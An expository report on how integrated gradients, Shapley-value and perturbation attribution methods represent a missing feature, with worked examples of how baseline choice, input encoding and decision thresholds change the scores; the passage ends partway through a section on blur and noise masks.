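# What counts as a missing feature in integrated gradients and related attribution methods

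## What a missing feature is and why integrated gradients needs one

Feature attribution methods explain one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for how much it contributed to that output. In a photograph, the features are pixels; in a medical record, they might be age and blood pressure. A large positive score means the feature raised the output, a large negative score means the feature lowered it, and a score near zero means the feature made little difference.

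People use these scores to check whether a model works for sensible reasons. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients (IG) and tried it on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The high scores fell on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions. In a chemistry network, the scores revealed a design fault. Several atoms in one molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours, because the network combined atom and bond features too incompletely to distinguish atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond.

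Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. An attribution method likewise has to compare the model's output with and without a feature to measure that feature's contribution. But most models cannot take an input with a part left out. A classifier built for pictures of 100 by 100 pixels needs 10,000 brightness values and will not run on 9,999, so something has to fill the gap. Researchers use the word "missingness" both for the absence of a feature and for whatever a method puts in its place.

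The problem exists even in the simplest models, where it is easy to overlook. A linear model of creditworthiness might add 2 points for each year in a job. For an applicant with 5 years of employment, that feature seems to contribute 10 points, the coefficient times the value. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this product implicitly assumes the alternative to the actual value is zero. Compared with an applicant who has 4 years of employment, the same feature contributes only 2 points.

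### The integrated gradients formula

In a linear model, the coefficient is also the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. Deep networks have gradients too, and software computes them quickly, so early methods scored pixels by the gradient at the image. But a network's output often levels off, which researchers call saturation. Once an image contains ample evidence for "goldfinch", making a feather slightly brighter barely changes the output, so the gradient is close to zero even if the network depends heavily on the feather.

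Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient method gives x no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at a single point with the gradients along a whole route. The user first picks a baseline, a reference input x' that stands for absence. The method then moves in a straight line from x' to the actual input x and adds up the gradients on the way. For feature i the score is

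IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

The expression x' + α(x − x') blends the baseline x' with the input x. It equals the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. With a black baseline, α = 0.3 gives the photograph at 30% of its brightness. The fraction inside the integral is the gradient with respect to feature i at that blend. Because α runs from 0 to 1, the integral is the average of this gradient along the path from baseline to input. The factor in front, xᵢ − x'ᵢ, is the change in feature i along that path. Multiplying the average gradient by this change gives an amount of output, which is what a score should be.

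For the function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the route passes through the points 2α. The slope is 1 while α is below one half and 0 afterwards, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance from baseline to input, which is 2, gives a score of 1, the full rise in the output.

For a real network nobody can solve the integral exactly, so the software takes m equally spaced points and averages the gradients there:

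IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂f(x' + (k/m)(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ, summed over k = 1, …, m

With m = 5, the example has points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Only the first two lie on the slope, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With m = 25 it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The user can check the computed scores by adding them up, because the exact scores sum to f(x) − f(x'), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness. If the computed total is far from that difference, the user raises m.

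In this formula, the baseline determines how much each feature changes, which blends the model processes, and the total that the scores add up to. Its influence on a deep network may be even larger than is apparent from the formula. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, along the route from baseline to photograph. The output for the correct class rises at small values of α and soon levels off, so most of the credit comes from blends close to the baseline and far from the photograph that the user wants explained.

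### Absence in a game

Another large family of attribution methods comes from cooperative game theory, where absence has a clear meaning. A coalition game has a set of players and a rule v that assigns a payoff to every group of players, or coalition. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. The problem is how to divide the profit among them.

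Lloyd Shapley's answer was to pay each player what that player adds on average. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Suppose employee A alone earns the company 4, B alone earns 2, and the two together earn 10. If A arrives first, A adds 4; if A arrives after B, A adds 8. The average is 6. B adds 2 or 6, an average of 4, and the two shares use up the 10 exactly. For d players the formula is

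φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the members of S come before i if all the players arrive in random order. The second bracket is what i adds to S. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, which is much of the reason the value became popular for explaining models. It takes a lot of computation because the number of coalitions doubles with every added player. In their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 features.

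Integrated gradients (IG) belongs to the same family, although its formula looks unlike the Shapley formula. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) explains the link. We can picture the baseline and the input as opposite corners of a box. A Shapley calculation follows the edges from one corner to the other, switching one feature at a time from its baseline value to its actual value, and averages over all possible orders. IG follows the diagonal, changing all the features together. If we divide each feature's change into m small slices and treat each slice as a separate player, a random order of slices traces a staircase through the box. As m grows, the staircases cluster around the diagonal, and for a smooth function the Shapley scores, summed over each feature's slices, approach the IG scores.

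The choice of path from the baseline to the input can still affect the result. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller value that limits the output, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. But both methods need a baseline, because both follow paths from it to the input.

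### When has a feature really been removed?

A pixel cannot be absent the way an employee can, because it always has some value, and black is as much a value as white. A machine-learning model is therefore not a coalition game until someone defines v(S), the value when only the features in S are present. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed one definition in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, now the best-known Shapley method. Because most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values, they defined v(S) as the model's expected output, averaged over the values that the missing features might have.

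Other methods represent missing features differently, often with little explanation of the choice. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods, not counting minor variants, that remove features and observe the effect. Some set the removed features to zero or grey. Others blur them, fill them in with a generative model, or average over values from a dataset. Integrated gradients is not on the list because it gradually introduces all features together and never removes a chosen set, but its baseline serves the same purpose as those replacement values.

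To compare the 26, Covert and colleagues needed a definition of removal that did not favour any of them. An ordinary model f takes a complete input. An explanation by removal needs a function F(x, S) that takes an input x together with a set S of the features that count as present. Covert and colleagues call F a subset function if it ignores all the other features:

F(x, S) = F(z, S) whenever the inputs x and z agree on every feature in S

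They call F a subset extension of f if, in addition, it gives the same output as f when all the features are present.

To test whether a feature is really missing, we can change its original value after declaring it removed. If the output changes, the feature was still there. Setting pixels to zero passes this test because the result is the same whatever the pixels were before. Blurring fails because a blurred pixel is a weighted average of the original pixel and its neighbours, so it still depends on the old values. An object as large as a mountain remains visible after the blur. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered copies of an input, also fails on tabular data. It replaces a removed value with one that differs from the original, so the replacement depends on the original. For a yes-or-no feature, a removed "yes" always becomes "no", so the replacement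 reveals the original value.

However, passing the test is only a weak reason to use a method. One group of methods trains a separate model for every subset of features. Covert and colleagues accept that this is technically an extension of the model trained on all the features, but its outputs for smaller subsets come from other models, so they reveal little about the model the user wanted explained. The definition also doesn't determine which replacement value to use, since constant black, white and grey all pass. In *Explaining by Removing* (2020), the longer version of their paper, Covert and colleagues treat removal as a choice independent of how a method then scores the features, so the scoring step doesn't determine how to represent a missing feature either. They build more than 60 new methods by recombining such choices.

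### Two pixels, three baselines

How much the replacement value matters is easiest to see in a model with two pixels. Let pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let

f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁) · x₂

This is a crude edge detector. The input to explain is (0, 1), a black left pixel and a white right pixel, which gives the highest output, 1. The gradient with respect to x₁ is −x₂, since brightening the left pixel weakens the edge. The gradient with respect to x₂ is 1 − x₁.

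With a black baseline, (0, 0), the left pixel is already black, so its value doesn't change and its score is 0. The right pixel's value rises from 0 to 1, and the slope is 1 all the way, so its score is 1.

With a white baseline, (1, 1), the roles swap. The right pixel doesn't change, so it scores 0. The left pixel changes by −1, from 1 to 0, and the slope is −1, so it scores (−1) × (−1) = 1.

With a mid-grey baseline, (0.5, 0.5), both pixels change along the path. At step α, the left pixel has the value 0.5(1 − α) and the right pixel 0.5(1 + α). The gradient for the left pixel is −0.5(1 + α), which averages −0.75 over the path. The pixel changes by −0.5, so its score is 0.375. The gradient for the right pixel is 1 − 0.5(1 − α) = 0.5(1 + α), which averages 0.75. The pixel changes by 0.5, so its score is also 0.375.

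| Baseline | Output at baseline | Change in output | Score of left pixel | Score of right pixel | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

All three rows explain the same model on the same input. In each row the scores add up to the change in output, so all three explanations are complete, but they strongly disagree. One attributes the whole change to the right pixel, another attributes it all to the left pixel, and the third splits a smaller change evenly between them.

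Switching to another attribution method does not resolve the disagreement among the three baselines. For example, a Shapley calculation that fills in absent pixels from the same baselines returns the same three pairs of scores. There is no error in the arithmetic and no failure of the removal test to correct. Averaging the black and white results gives a fourth answer, (0.5, 0.5), which differs from the result for the shade halfway between black and white.

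Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) splits the credit equally, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives everything to x₂. They regard both answers as valid, each for its own comparison, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats the various ways of representing absence in Shapley methods as not interchangeable, because each carries its own assumptions about the data and about what the explanation is for. This is a fair description of the mathematics, but it leaves a user who has one photograph and wants one heatmap without a rule for choosing. Researchers have proposed five:

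- Absence is a neutral input, one that carries no signal and on which the model's output is near zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues hold of the all-black image.
- Absence is the loss of detail, so that a heavily blurred copy of the picture can serve as the baseline, an option that *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* examines.
- Absence is not knowing a feature's value, which a method should represent, as Lundberg and Lee do, by averaging over the values that the feature could have.
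- Absence is whatever the model itself has learned to treat as missing, since arbitrary fixed replacements can skew its predictions, an effect that *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls missingness bias.
- Absence is a comparison that the user chooses to suit the question, such as the healthy version of a diseased patient's scan that Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) propose in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*.

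## Absence as a neutral input

Blaming a cause for an outcome involves a comparison with the case where that cause is absent, so Sundararajan and colleagues look for a baseline input that lacks the causes of the prediction. They argue that most deep networks have a natural baseline, an input on which the prediction is neutral. This input should carry no signal, and the network's output for it should be close to zero.

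The condition on the output follows from completeness. If f(x') is close to zero, the IG scores add up to the whole prediction, and a user can read them as shares of it without thinking about the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues report that in their chemistry network, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score for one molecule, and all other pairs −3%. Such percentages would mean little if the baseline's output were high. The mid-grey baseline in the two-pixel example had an output of 0.25, so its scores added up to only three quarters of the prediction.

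The condition on signal is needed because an input that still contains signal can easily be made to produce a near-zero output. A tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph can drastically change a network's output, and the altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Someone could adjust a photograph of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" is exactly zero. The photograph would then meet the output condition for a baseline when explaining a picture of an elephant. But the path would run from a microscope to an elephant, so traces of the microscope could appear in the heatmap.

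### Black images and zero embeddings

For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues choose the all-black image because it signifies the absence of objects. They acknowledge that an image of random noise also contains no objects, but prefer black because it may give cleaner pictures of edges. That reason concerns how heatmaps look rather than what counts as absence.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives a different argument for text than for images. Each word enters a text network as an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and the paper's baseline sets all of these numbers to zero. This is not a valid input to a text network, whereas a black image is a valid input to an image network. The paper defends the zero baseline mathematically, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so zero is the limit of unimportance. It applies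 this baseline to a network that predicts what type of answer a question needs. The words "how many" rightly scored high as a sign of a numeric answer, but the name "charles" scored high as a sign of a yes-or-no question, which exposed a spurious pattern in the model.

Training arranges words in a way that makes the zero embedding count as empty, but black counts as empty because people see nothing in it. A black image is not necessarily neutral for an image network. A classifier with 1,000 classes assigns them probabilities that sum to 1 even when the input is black, so the image can score low for "elephant" and high for another class.

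To decide whether an input is neutral, researchers often check only the network's output. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark that tests attribution methods on models of molecules, justifies its all-zero baseline by noting that all of its networks predict "no pattern present" for that input.

### The axioms hold for every baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues listed properties that an attribution method ought to have, which they call axioms, and looked for a method that satisfied them. They did not try to show by experiment that integrated gradients is right, because every test they could think of failed to separate the effects of altering the data from flaws in the model and flaws in the attribution method.

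| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero. |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | If the output never depends on a feature, that feature's score is zero. |
| Implementation invariance | If two networks give the same output for every input, they get the same scores. |
| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x'). |
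| Linearity | For a combined model a·f + b·g, each score is a times the score for f plus b times the score for g. |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, their scores are equal. |

The plain gradient breaks sensitivity (a) because it gives no credit to a feature once the output has levelled off. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline backwards through the layers, breaks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks that compute the same function in different ways. One applies ReLU to ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂), the other to ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂). The two quantities differ only when x₁ is below 1, where neither is positive, so the outer ReLU turns both into 0 and the outputs always agree. At the input (3, 1), with baseline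 (0, 0), both networks output 1. IG gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, while DeepLIFT gives those scores for one and 2 and −1 for the other.

None of the six axioms restricts the choice of x'. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that IG satisfies implementation invariance, linearity, dummy and completeness for any baseline. Implementation invariance holds because IG uses only gradients, which depend on what a network computes and not on how it does so. Linearity holds because the gradient of a·f + b·g is a times the gradient of f plus b times the gradient of g, wherever the path starts. IG satisfies dummy because if the output ignores a feature, the gradient for that feature is zero along every path, and so is its score. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since integrating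 the gradient along the line from x' to x gives f(x) − f(x') for any two endpoints.

Sensitivity (a) then follows, because a feature that does not change between baseline and input scores zero in IG, so if only one feature changes, it receives the whole difference in output. IG preserves symmetry because two interchangeable features that start at equal values and end at equal values stay equal all along a straight line, and so do their gradients. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that IG's properties hold regardless of the baseline.

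The doctored microscope image therefore satisfies all six axioms as well as the black image does, as would a photograph of a different elephant. The arguments for using the black image have to rest on the two conditions on output and signal, which are not among the axioms.

### Zero demand and zero degrees

Much of the theory behind IG comes from economics, where zero had a clear meaning. In a cost-sharing problem, several users of a service divide its bill. Each feature value xᵢ corresponds to one user's demand, the model f to the total cost, and the scores to the users' shares. IG corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley sharing rule.

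A household can use no water, so zero demand is a natural baseline. Serving no demand costs nothing, and extra demand never lowers the bill. Machine learning features often lack a zero that represents absence. For example, a pixel value of zero is still a shade. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal.

The cost-sharing literature also has an axiom that denies zero any special status. Affine scale invariance concerns changes of unit. Let T be a conversion that multiplies one feature by a constant c and adds a constant d. The axiom is

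A(x, x', f) = A(T(x), T(x'), f ∘ T⁻¹)

Here A stands for the scores, and f ∘ T⁻¹ is the model adapted to the new units. It converts a value back to the old units and then applies f. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) that earlier papers misstated the axiom by applying T a second time instead of undoing it.

Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the axiom with temperature. Suppose a model adds 1 point for each degree Celsius. On a 20 °C day, with a baseline of 0 °C, temperature scores 20. In Fahrenheit, the day is 68 °F and the baseline is 32 °F, and the converted model also gives 20. But an analyst who leaves the baseline at 0 for the Fahrenheit model compares the day with −17.8 °C, and temperature scores 37.8. IG satisfies the axiom, but the analyst has to convert the baseline along with the input and the model.

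Sundararajan and Najmi use the axiom to turn any attribution problem into one with a zero baseline. They subtract the baseline from the input, feature by feature, flip the sign of any feature that would come out negative, and adjust the model to match. A baseline that is a white image, a grey image or a photograph of a dog can therefore become the zero vector without changing any scores.

### Is integrated gradients the only method that fits?

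Even if the axioms leave the baseline open, they might determine the method once someone has picked a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that they do. Their argument starts from path methods, which replace the straight line with some other route γ from baseline to input:

scoreᵢ = ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(γ(α)) / ∂xᵢ ] × [ dγᵢ(α) / dα ] dα

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that also preserves symmetry. Both claims later needed revision.

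The claim about path methods rests on a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem does not apply to neural networks. Friedman assumed that costs never fall as demand rises, but a network's output can fall as a pixel brightens. He also assumed that the baseline is zero and that no share is negative, whereas a network's baseline can be any input and negative scores are normal.

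Without those assumptions, the axioms allow strange methods. For example, a method could attribute f = x₁ · x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), along a path that goes once around the edge of the unit square before following the diagonal. On the lap, x₁ first rises while x₂ is 0, which changes neither score. Then x₂ rises while x₁ is 1, which adds 1 to x₂'s score. Next, x₁ falls while x₂ is 1, which subtracts 1 from x₁'s score. Finally, x₂ falls while x₁ is 0, which has no effect. The diagonal adds 0.5 to each score, so the final scores are −0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. But x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output in the square.

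Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction, so it does not describe this method. Lundstrom and colleagues correct the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no score may be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline to their actual values. The methods that satisfy this axiom, completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly the monotone path methods and weighted averages of them. The Shapley calculation that fills in missing features from a baseline is one such average, taken over all paths that switch one feature at a time.

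The claim about symmetry failed for another reason. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, noticed that the axiom constrains the path only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. They constructed a path with a bend whose size depends on how far apart the two values are. The bend disappears when the values match, so the method preserves symmetry even though the path is curved when they differ. They call the example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines because of it.

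Lerma and Lucas also tightened the proof of completeness. The original proof relied on the network being differentiable almost everywhere, but the path can lie entirely within the set of points where it is not. For max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), x₁ equals x₂ all along the path, so the partial derivatives do not exist there and the IG formula is undefined. Completeness holds if the function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its steepness is bounded, and is differentiable at almost every point on the path.

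Affine scale invariance, which gives zero no special status, closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both this axiom and symmetry preservation. Shifting and rescaling features can turn any baseline, and any input that differs from it in every feature, into (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1), so under the axiom the path must have the same shape in all cases. In that standard case, all features have equal values at both ends, so symmetry forces them to move together along a straight line.

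Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give other sets of axioms that single out IG, each with at least one disputable condition. One such condition, proportionality, requires the scores to be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. This is fair for investors who put money into a common fund, but they admit that it looks less natural for machine learning.

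Another characterisation starts from products of powers. For example, with baseline (0, 0), the function f = x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ has output 2¹⁰¹ at (2, 2). The Shapley calculation gives each feature half of this output, while IG gives x₁ 100/101 of it, because 100 of the 101 factors are x₁. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find IG's division equitable, but they think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists, and they treat the rarer axioms as a guide to when IG is suitable. All of these results assume that the baseline has already been chosen.

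### One baseline, two sets of scores

Sundararajan and Najmi gave the name Baseline Shapley to the Shapley calculation with a fixed baseline. In terms of the coalition games described earlier, it defines the value of a set S as

v(S) = f(x_S ; x'_{N∖S})

The features in S keep their actual values, and the others take their baseline values. Baseline Shapley therefore represents an absent feature by its baseline value, as IG does. If the baseline fully determined what absence means for an explanation, the two methods should agree.

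Baseline Shapley and IG often give the same scores. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that the scores are identical when the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature or a plain product of the features. This is why the two-pixel edge detector gave the same scores under either method. The scores differ when features interact in more complicated ways. For x₁ · x₂² at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), their formulas give each feature 1/2 under Baseline Shapley, but 1/3 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂ under IG.

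Sundararajan and Najmi compare the methods on (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 216. At each point (5α, α) on the IG path, both features have the same gradient, 3 × (6α)², which averages 36 over the path. Multiplying by the distances 5 and 1 gives scores of 180 and 36.

Baseline Shapley uses only the outputs at the corners, which are 0 with neither feature, 125 with x₁ alone, 1 with x₂ alone, and 216 with both. Adding x₁ first contributes 125 and adding it after x₂ contributes 215, for an average of 170. For x₂ the contributions are 1 and 91, for an average of 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the IG result a bit more principled because its ratio of 5 to 1 matches the feature values. This reason again relies on the proportionality axiom, so it is persuasive only to the extent that the axiom is.

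Their other example is the smaller of two values, min(x₁, x₂), at the same input. Along the straight path, x₂ is the smaller, so IG gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. For Baseline Shapley, Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5, and explain that x₁ acts to raise the minimum while x₂ acts to lower it. Those numbers do not follow from their definition. The output is 0 at (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 1), and 1 at (5, 1). Whichever feature is switched from 0 to its input value last adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each scores 1/2. A score of −1.5 would also violate non-decreasing positivity, since raising either value cannot lower the minimum. The correct scores match the even split that the Shapley value gave for this function at (1, 3).

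| Function at (5, 1), baseline (0, 0) | IG | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | 0 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

How much this matters in practice depends on the model. Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo generated 10,000 data points from known formulas with five or eight features and trained neural networks on them. They computed IG and Baseline Shapley scores at 100 random inputs and concluded that the differences were not excessively large. They recommend Baseline Shapley because it also works for models built from decision trees, which have no gradients to integrate. Their study covers only small tables of data. The two methods' paths have much less in common on images, where IG passes through dimmer copies of the photograph and Baseline Shapley passes through patchworks of black and original pixels.

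### Zero depends on the encoding

Software stores pictures as numbers, and the number for black varies between systems. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed how this affects a zero baseline. They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then built a twin network for the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0.

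The second network needed no training of its own. A neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b, where x is the pixels, w is the weights and b is a constant. If every picture shifts by m, changing the constant to b − w·m cancels the shift exactly. The two networks therefore had the same weights and the same accuracy of 98.3%, and their outputs and gradients were identical for corresponding pictures.

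Kindermans and colleagues hold that an explanation should not change when the model's behaviour does not, a requirement they call input invariance. IG with a zero baseline failed this requirement. The heatmaps for the two networks differed because the zero vector is a black picture for the original network and a white one for the other. When they instead defined the baseline as the lowest pixel value in the dataset, the baseline shifted with the data and the heatmaps matched.

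In the two-pixel edge detector, a zero baseline is black if pixel values run from 0 to 1, white if they run from −1 to 0, and mid-grey if they run from −1 to 1. Setting "baseline = 0" can therefore produce any of the three conflicting explanations computed earlier for the same model and input.

Using the lowest pixel value as the baseline can fail when the shift varies between pixels. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered box to all the digit images and again adjusted the constants so that the outputs stayed the same. The box then appeared in the IG heatmaps with either baseline. In another experiment, they calculated a shift from a hand-drawn cat and limited it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit remained visible. The heatmaps meant to explain the digit then showed a cat.

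Kindermans and colleagues treat these results as evidence against the attribution methods. For IG, affine scale invariance suggests that the fault lies only in rules such as "use zero" or "use the lowest value", which fix a baseline regardless of how the data was prepared. If the baseline shifts with the pictures, from x' to x' + m, then x − x' and all the gradients stay the same, and so does every score. But a user who receives prepared data with no record of the preparation may not know how to shift the baseline. Kindermans and colleagues note that a person would spot the cat in a heatmap, but that a similar distortion in a model of sound or language could go unnoticed.

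They suggest normalising the data before attribution, which would undo these particular shifts, though they consider it far from a systematic solution. Normalisation also changes which colour zero represents. Developers of image networks usually subtract each colour channel's average and divide by its standard deviation before a picture enters the network, so zero stands for the average colour instead of black. Other systems rescale pixels to run from −1 to 1, as *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) does, so black is −1 and zero is mid-grey. A user who passes an array of zeros to such a network as a black image is actually passing a grey one.

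The choice of baseline affects IG's test results. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports IG's DiffID scores with several baselines on 500 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. DiffID is calculated by adding and removing pixels in order of their attribution scores, and higher values are better. IG scored 0.156 with a zero image, 0.272 with an image of the average value in each channel, and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the picture. Whatever this test proves about absence, the gap is large enough that "zero baseline" doesn't adequately describe a method unless the encoding is also given.

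### Neutral at the decision threshold

A near-zero output plausibly indicates a neutral input when the output measures the evidence for one class among many, but not in a yes-or-no decision. For example, if a model predicts the probability that a customer will default on a debt, an output of 0 is a confident prediction that the customer will pay.

In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) define neutrality by how people use a model. An output value α is neutral if the decision depends on whether the model's output is above or below it. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, they set α at 0.5. Absence then means that the model's output gives the user no reason to decide either way.

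The choice of baseline changes what the scores add up to. For a customer with a predicted default probability of 0.8, the scores sum to about 0.8 if the baseline's output is near zero, and to 0.3 if the baseline is at the threshold of 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted the scores to divide up the whole prediction, but with a baseline at the threshold, the scores divide up only the amount by which the prediction exceeds it.

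Many inputs produce an output of exactly 0.5, so the threshold alone does not determine a baseline. Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice with a condition they call fairness, which puts every feature at a comparable point in its own range. Suppose that debt raises the predicted risk and income lowers it in a single-layer network. For a number p between 0 and 1, they set debt at the value that a fraction p of customers fall below, and income at the value that a fraction 1 − p fall below. At p = 0 this gives the lowest debt with the highest income, and at p = 1 it gives the reverse. If the network and the feature distributions are continuous, the output rises without jumps from its minimum to its maximum, so it must equal 0.5 at some p. A computer can find that point by raising p in small steps.

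Networks with several layers have no such simple ordering, because a feature may raise the output in one place and lower it in another. Izzo and colleagues treat each neuron as a small single-layer network and work backwards from the output. This produces a set of baselines, which they use together. The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

They compared the threshold baseline with zero, the average, the most distant data point and samples from the training data. The tests used 100 artificial datasets with five independent features each, and records of credit card customers with 23 features. In one test, they removed features step by step and tracked how far the model's output was from undecided, a distance that is zero exactly when the output is 0.5. Only the threshold baseline brought this distance steadily down to zero on all the data.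 But it was certain to reach zero, because they had chosen it to have an output of 0.5.

In a second, more independent test, Izzo and colleagues replaced the features ranked most important with averages, retrained the model and measured how much its performance dropped. Baselines sampled from the training data did best on the artificial datasets, and the threshold baseline did best on the credit card records. They conclude that the two rank features about equally well, so the main reason to prefer the threshold is the meaning it gives the scores.

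*FRInGe* (2026) also defines the reference point through the model's predictions. It places the reference in the space of predicted distributions, the lists of probabilities that a model assigns to its classes, so nobody has to pick a neutral picture by hand. Izzo and colleagues' method is hard to extend to photographs. They tested it only on yes-or-no decisions about tabular data. An image classifier with 1,000 classes has no single threshold, and the exponential search is infeasible for a network with dozens of layers.

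## Absence as destroyed image detail

In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) argue that pixels never influence a vision model on their own, because the information lies in larger patterns such as edges and textures. If so, the search for a neutral pixel value is misguided. A face is absent from a photograph once its pattern is destroyed, whether by a black rectangle, random static or a heavy blur.

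This view is intuitive, but it doesn't specify who or what must be unable to recover the pattern. Whether the pattern can be recovered from a damaged picture may depend on whether a person, a classifier or a mathematician with access to the pixel values is examining it.

### Flat colour, noise and blur

In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) explain a classifier's output by searching for the smallest region of a photograph whose deletion makes the score for a class drop sharply. Ideally, they would have deleted regions by simulating plausible changes to a real photograph, but they had no model of how photographs arise, so they used three substitutes.

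A mask m assigns each pixel u a number from 1 (keep) to 0 (delete). The altered pixel is then one of the following:

- Flat colour: m(u) · x(u) + (1 − m(u)) · μ, where μ is an average colour.
- Noise: m(u) · x(u) + (1 − m(u)) · η(u), where η(u) is a separate random draw for each pixel.
- Blur: a weighted average of the pixels around u, with weights that follow a bell curve of width σ₀ · (1 − m(u)). They set σ₀ to 10 pixels.

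The original paper prints the blur width as σ₀ · m(u), which would blur the pixels the mask keeps. This report uses the corrected form from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023).

A computer then adjusts the mask to minimise λ · Σ(1 − m(u)) + f(altered image), where f is the score for the class. The first term adds λ for every pixel deleted, so the search deletes only what lowers the score enough to offset this increase.

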